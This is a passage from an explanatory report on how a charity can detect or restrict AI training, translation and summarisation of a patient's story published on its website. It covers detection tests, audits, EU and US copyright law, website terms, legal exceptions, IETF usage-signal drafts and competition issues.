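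| Data watermarks | One mark across many documents | Reliable from about 90 occurrences in BLOOM | The tester chooses the rate |

All the methods that use planted strings work only for pages the provider collects after the charity adds the strings. They also work best when the tester can see the probabilities the model assigns to a text, which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't show their users. The charity could instead ask an assistant to complete a string, but a model may have learned something about a string without being able to produce it.

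### When the test finds nothing

Even if only one of the charity's 100 planted strings ranks first, the model may have trained on every page. A string that appears once among trillions of words may leave too weak a trace to measure, and software that cleans web pages may remove a line of random characters while keeping the story above it. The provider could also have trained on the reader's French translation or on questions and answers about the story, neither of which would contain the string. Or it could have trained a smaller model that the charity has no way to test.

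A negative result is therefore evidence that no training took place only if the test would probably have detected training. Researchers can measure that probability on models they train themselves, but the charity can't do so for a commercial model unless the provider agrees to train on some marked pages and report which ones.

### Audits and published summaries

An auditor inside the company can check much more than an outsider can. If the charity supplied its planted strings and a copy of the story, the auditor could search the training files for them. One match would be enough to show that the story was included, and finding none would be much better evidence of its absence than a test on the model that failed to detect it. The auditor could also check the labels on chat logs and the record of which jobs read them. But the company decides which files to hand over, unless a court or regulator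 can compel it.

Lawsuits have allowed some outside checks, though few charities could afford a search like the one *The New York Times* made of OpenAI's training data in 2024. The newspaper's experts worked on machines that OpenAI controlled. Its lawyers said that the search had taken more than 150 hours when OpenAI's engineers erased some of the results by mistake. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original file names and folders.

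The EU's AI Act requires a disclosure that is cheaper to produce and less detailed. Under Article 53, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU has to publish a summary of the model's training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, companies list the names of their crawlers, the period in which the crawlers collected data and the largest sources. For scraped pages, most companies have to list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. They also have to state whether they trained on users' interactions with their products.

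The charity could use the crawler names and dates to interpret its own log. But its website is probably too small to be in the top 10%, and it would learn from the line about users' chats only that the company trains on chats, which it could already find on the settings pages. The template doesn't require companies to list individual pages, and the charity couldn't tell from a summary whether the patient's story was in the data.

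### Orders to delete models

Regulators can also order a company to delete what it built from data it shouldn't have used. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum had told some users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on, but it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. It had also kept photos from closed accounts. The company used some users' photos to develop face recognition technology that it offered to business customers.

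The FTC's order required Everalbum to delete the photos from closed accounts, the numerical descriptions of people's faces made without their consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. The FTC imposed similar terms on WW (formerly Weight Watchers) in 2022 over children's data, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops.

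European regulators have a comparable power. The European Data Protection Board's December 2024 opinion says that, depending on the case, an authority may order a company to erase unlawfully processed data, the whole training dataset or the model itself.

Everalbum's models had a narrow purpose, but a general assistant may have hundreds of millions of users, so a regulator would hesitate to have the whole model deleted because of one patient's story. It would more likely order the provider to remove the story from its files and keep it out of the next model, and the provider would then report that it had done so. If the charity had planted strings on its pages, it could repeat the ranking test on the new model. But even if no planted string ranked first, the model might have trained on the pages again and retained too little for the test to detect.

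## Who has the authority to restrict a use?

A restriction binds a company only if a law, an agreement or the company's own commitment gives it force. A provider that ignores the charity's notice may have infringed copyright, broken a contract, breached data protection law or gone back on a public promise, or it may have done nothing unlawful. Usage signals don't settle which, because preferences "do not themselves create rights or prohibitions", as Keller and Thomson wrote in draft 05 of the IETF vocabulary in December 2025.

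### Reserving text and data mining in the EU

Copyright gives the owner of a text control over copies of it, and software can't analyse a web page without copying it. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive therefore lets anyone, including a commercial company, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis that generates information, such as patterns and correlations. Owners can withdraw the permission by expressly reserving their rights, and for online works they should do so in a machine-readable way.

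The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice. In it, they promise to follow robots.txt and to "identify and comply with other appropriate machine-readable protocols", as quoted in a presentation at the web standards body W3C (2025).

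Only the copyright owner can make a reservation, and the website's operator doesn't always own the copyright. If the patient wrote the story and kept the copyright, the charity needs the patient's authority to reserve anything. If a member of staff wrote it after an interview, the charity probably owns the text, and the patient has no copyright in a story about their own life.

Courts have disagreed about what counts as machine-readable:

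| Who | When | What a valid reservation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court | Late 2024 | No particular format, but software must be able to detect and process it |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | A ban in a policy on a public web page can be enough |
| Hamburg's higher regional court | December 2025 | Software must be able to interpret it and leave the work out automatically |
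| Advocate General Szpunar (advice to the EU's Court of Justice) | November 2026 | Robots.txt is enough; website terms may be, if current crawlers reliably understand them |

The Hamburg case concerns LAION, a non-profit association that built a free dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had copied his pictures from a stock photo site whose terms reserved its rights in ordinary language. A lower court suggested in 2024 that such terms might be machine-readable, because language models can process them. The appeal court disagreed because it judged the terms by the technology of late 2021, when LAION made the copies, and found that software could not then have acted on them automatically.

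In Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), Paul Keller, who also edits the IETF vocabulary, doubts that a court would reach the same result on copies made in 2025. The ruling is also not final. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case in September 2026 and will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

The charity's sentence "no AI training" might therefore count as a reservation today, but the same refusal in robots.txt is much safer. Language models can process the sentence, but the agents in *ScrapeBench* misread many of the website terms they opened, which weakens the argument that crawlers understand such terms reliably. Vocabulary is also a problem, because the directive defines text and data mining but no EU law defines "AI summaries". LAION argued in court that software can only obey restrictions it can classify without guessing.

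### Does the reservation reach retrieval?

The Hamburg ruling gives some reason to think so. LAION made the disputed copies of Kneschke's pictures to run them through an existing model, which checked whether each description matched its image. The court treated this as text and data mining, although LAION was not training a model on the pictures. If using a document as a model's input can be mining, an owner's reservation can forbid it.

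However, LAION's software produced a judgement about each picture, while an assistant that translates the patient's story gives a reader the text itself. If translating the story isn't mining, Article 4 doesn't permit it, a reservation under Article 4 doesn't affect it, and the ordinary rules on copying apply instead.

The EU's Court of Justice is considering those rules in *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, says that between June 2023 and May 2024 Google's chatbot infringed the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications. Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general, advised the Court on 3 November 2026. The judges often follow such advice but don't have to, and they have not set a date for their judgment.

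Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles. He answered them anyway, for completeness, and concluded that the mining exception generally permits training. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he added that developers must respect reservations and must not use obviously illegal sources or evade technical protection.

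*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) treats retrieval differently, classing it as an online use of a press publication, so the publishers' right can apply. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a chatbot may infringe if it accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone remains free to repeat the facts.

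Like Company's own example probably fails this test. Its site had reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. When a user asked Gemini for a summary, it described a 25-metre pool and local fears for the environment, neither of which was in the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Publishers who want to complain about invented details need to rely on a different law.

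Under Szpunar's approach, the provider is responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model or if it has no credible and effective measures against them. The provider couldn't avoid responsibility by arguing that the assistant is only the reader's tool.

Bonadio, Guadamuz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, that paraphrased summaries fall outside the press publishers' right. Szpunar, however, doesn't accept paraphrase as a complete defence. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, urged the Court to be cautious because the facts of the case are "murky".

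The shared training token covers only training, so it doesn't affect any of this. PPC Land's *Czech publishers get new robots.txt shield against AI scrapers* reports that Czech publishers have extended their own robots.txt standard to real-time AI answers. But a line in robots.txt may not be the kind of barrier Szpunar has in mind, since crawlers can ignore it.

The patient's story is probably not a press publication, which the directive defines as mainly journalistic, so the charity would rely on ordinary copyright, which also protects wording but not facts. A complete French translation carries over the author's expression, and copyright owners control translations, so the charity's permission to translate has legal value. A short summary in new words mostly repeats what happened to the patient, which nobody owns. Copyright therefore does little to support the charity's ban on summaries,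 which is also the one term that the usage signals can't express.

### Retrieval and training in the United States

American law has no equivalent of the EU reservation. AI companies rely on fair use, a defence to copyright claims. A court considers, among other things, whether the new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it harms the original's market. An owner's refusal doesn't defeat the defence, and American courts have treated robots.txt files as requests, according to Financier Worldwide's *Data scraping, AI and the battle for the open web*.

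The US Copyright Office compared training with retrieval in its May 2025 report on generative AI training. It expected that training a general model on a large and varied collection would often be "transformative", which favours fair use, though much would depend on how the company then used the model. It thought retrieval was less likely to be transformative when the system summarises or shortens the works it retrieves, such as news articles, instead of linking to them.

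Trial courts leaned the same way in 2025. In June, one federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Another ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had shown too little harm to the market for their books, but warned that better evidence could change the result in other cases. In November, a New York judge let news publishers go ahead with a claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere copied their articles too closely, deciding only that the claim was plausible. Anthropic settled its case for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court will review that ruling, though appeals courts may decide the same question differently in other cases.

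Copyright law on both sides of the Atlantic restricts training less than it restricts answers that replace the page. That suits a newspaper that is losing visitors, but the patient needs the opposite, because a model that strangers use is a greater risk to them than a summary for one reader. Copyright protects authors and investors, and the patient's interest isn't commercial.

### When website terms add something

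Website terms can restrict uses that copyright allows, but they bind only people who agree to them. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice let the airline Ryanair rely on its terms to restrict use of flight data even if neither copyright nor the EU's database right protected the data.

Courts enforce terms fairly readily when a person has ticked a box or opened an account, but much less readily when the terms are only linked at the foot of the page. Crawlers and people reading a charity's public website don't tick a box to accept the terms. In January 2024 a Californian judge found that Meta's terms didn't stop the data company Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. A few months later another judge refused to let the social network X stop the same company from copying public posts, because X's users owned the posts and X could not use its terms to create a private copyright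 of its own.

Terms therefore add most where a site requires a login or the two sides have negotiated a licence. They can also matter without an agreement if a court accepts them as a reservation under Article 4, because a copyright owner can make a reservation without the other side's consent.

The IETF's working group had to decide how its signals relate to a site's terms. In April 2026, one member proposed that the terms should prevail over the signals as a matter of law. According to the IETF minutes, others objected that terms a site declares on its own differ from a negotiated contract, and that a standards body can't rank legal documents. The group left the question to each country's law, so the standard won't settle which prevails when a charity's terms and robots.txt file contradict each other.

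### Exceptions that private terms cannot remove

The charity wants visits to its website, the reader wants the useful part of the story, and the patient wants people to understand it correctly without compromising the patient's privacy. Other people with the illness may benefit if researchers can study hundreds of such stories. The public is not represented when a website negotiates with an AI company, so lawmakers have protected some uses from restriction by either.

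Article 3 of the 2019 directive lets research organisations, libraries, archives and museums mine works they can lawfully access for scientific research. Owners can't reserve these rights, and Article 7 makes contract terms that forbid such mining unenforceable. The Hamburg court accepted LAION as a research organisation, so the stock photo site's terms would not have stopped its mining even if they had been perfectly machine-readable. This worries photographers because companies can train commercial models on a dataset that a research body built under the exception.

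A separate 2017 EU directive allows people who are blind, or who have another disability that prevents them from reading ordinary text, to make a copy in a format they can use. Someone acting for them may also make the copy, and no contract can override this right. A spoken version of the story would probably qualify for the reader who has had a stroke, if the stroke affected their reading. A summary is less likely to qualify, because the directive requires the copy to respect the integrity of the work as far as the new format allows, and a summary leaves out most of the work.

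These exceptions override copyright and contracts but not data protection law. A university could mine the patients' stories despite the charity's refusal, but it would still have to justify using health data and protect the people the stories describe.

### The list that disappeared from the standard

Draft 05 of the IETF vocabulary went beyond the legal exceptions. Keller and Thomson wrote that a company could ignore a preference where "widely recognized priorities" justified it, and they listed free expression, safety, education, scholarship, research, preservation, interoperability and accessibility. Their examples included automatic captions for disabled people, a museum making old web collections easier to search, and a website using uploaded files to build tools for detecting harmful content.

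The list was gone by draft 07 (August 2026), in which Keller and Thomson state that the document does not consider "situations or purposes that might justify following or not-following expressed preferences".

Supporters of the list had argued at the April meeting that libraries and universities avoid legal risk and need reassurance. Without the list, a university's lawyers might tell its researchers to obey every signal, even where the law lets them ignore it. One member wanted to turn the examples into formal exclusions, so that the group wouldn't have to protect them again in every category.

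Opponents answered that a technical group has no mandate to write policy on who may use the web. Two members also objected to a paragraph on historical practice that they found too close to American ideas such as fair use. The list was also weak because it was open-ended and anyone could apply it to themselves. A company training a commercial model could call its work research, and a publisher could do little except sue.

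The deletion changed no one's legal rights, because both drafts leave copyright exceptions as they are and neither could have created new ones. It may still change what software does, because an engineer who builds an assistant from the standard will find detailed rules for detecting a refusal and nothing about when a disabled reader's need outweighs it. The group's decision is defensible for a standard that has to work in countries with different laws, but it leaves providers to write the exceptions into their own products, and cautious providers may not do so.

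### When the page is silent

The IETF draft sets no default for pages without a statement, so whether a use of those pages is allowed depends on the law, which differs for each use.

Article 4 permits mining unless the rightsholder objects, and Szpunar reads mining to include training. He rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open have implicitly consented to chatbots reusing them through retrieval. On his view, a news site that says nothing allows training on its articles but has not agreed to let Gemini retell them closely. Silence also gives a company no legal ground to process personal data. Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* reports that proposed European guidelines would go further and count technical refusals such as robots.txt when judging whether a company collected personal data lawfully. Zyte sells web scraping and dislikes the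 proposal.

Permitting use by default puts the burden of objecting on those least likely to know about the default, such as small charities and people whose stories appear on somebody else's site. If the default were refusal, many old pages with no owner left to ask would drop out of use altogether, including from archives and research collections. Service companies can also choose for their customers, as Cloudflare did when it refused training on behalf of millions of domains.

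The default for a page with no stated restrictions should depend on the use. A reader should be able to have the page translated or summarised, because they can already read it and usually won't share the result. For training, the default should also depend on the page's content. A leaflet about diet raises little difficulty, but a provider that finds a named private person's medical history should leave it out of the training data even if nobody has objected.

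### Refusals that cost search traffic

A right to refuse does little for a publisher if using it takes the site out of search. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) finds this problem in Szpunar's reasoning. Szpunar writes that his test "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. A few paragraphs earlier, he acknowledges that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results.

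Schrepel argues that if the two sides fail to agree, the publisher may lose its main source of readers, while the chatbot can use another publisher's article on the same event. By Schrepel's count, Szpunar gives no source for 18 of his 34 claims about the market. Szpunar's opinion also doesn't cite any of the five competition authorities that have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020.

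The European Commission opened an investigation into the same conduct about eleven months before the opinion. EU competition law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, which can include forcing a trading partner to accept one thing to get another. The European Publishers Council argued in a submission published by the British government that Google's AI Overviews are "a competition issue" and not purely a copyright one. Britain's competition authority has already required Google to let sites opt out of AI features in Search.

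Google can argue that generated answers are now part of search, and that search engines have always decided how to present their results. That is a fair defence of offering the answers, but it doesn't explain why a site must contribute to them to be listed. Google's new Search Console control suggests that the company can separate listing a site from using its content in generated answers, although a single switch still covers both training Gemini and grounding its answers.

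Competition law can give publishers a real choice about how their documents are used, but that doesn't show they should have it. If publishers could refuse each use separately, a charity could refuse summaries without losing search traffic, and readers who can't manage the full text would be worse off. A dialysis clinic with damaging reviews would have the same option.

### The patient's story under the four views

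The table applies each view to the charity's notice, for a reader who asks for a French version and then a summary in a chat that the provider may later train on:

| Who or what decides | French translation | Summary | Training on the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher | Allowed, as the notice states | Refused | Refused |
| The reader | Allowed | Allowed | Not defended, because it isn't done for the reader |
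| The purpose at collection | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably refused, unless the provider removes such stories |
| The norms of the setting | Allowed | Usually allowed, unless a promise to the patient outweighs the reader's need | Refused in most cases |

All four views allow the translation. Three give reasons against the training, while the reader's-tool argument only fails to justify it. The reader's consent doesn't justify the training either, because the story is the patient's.

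The agreement also depends on the facts of this case. If the charity sold permission to train on the page, the publisher's view would allow training, but the two views that protect the patient would still count against it. If the page were a leaflet on diet, only the publisher would have grounds to object. If the patient asked the charity to take the story down, data protection law would give the request some force, but a reader who had saved the French version could reasonably keep it.

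The views differ on the summary, where the charity's ban has its weakest legal support. The best reason to honour the ban is that the charity may have made the patient a promise, but the assistant can't know whether it did. The charity could help by giving its reason in the notice, for example, "The patient asked us not to allow AI summaries." The assistant could then tell the reader whose wish they would be setting aside. Someone could forge the same sentence, but it would be hard to believe on the clinic's bad reviews.
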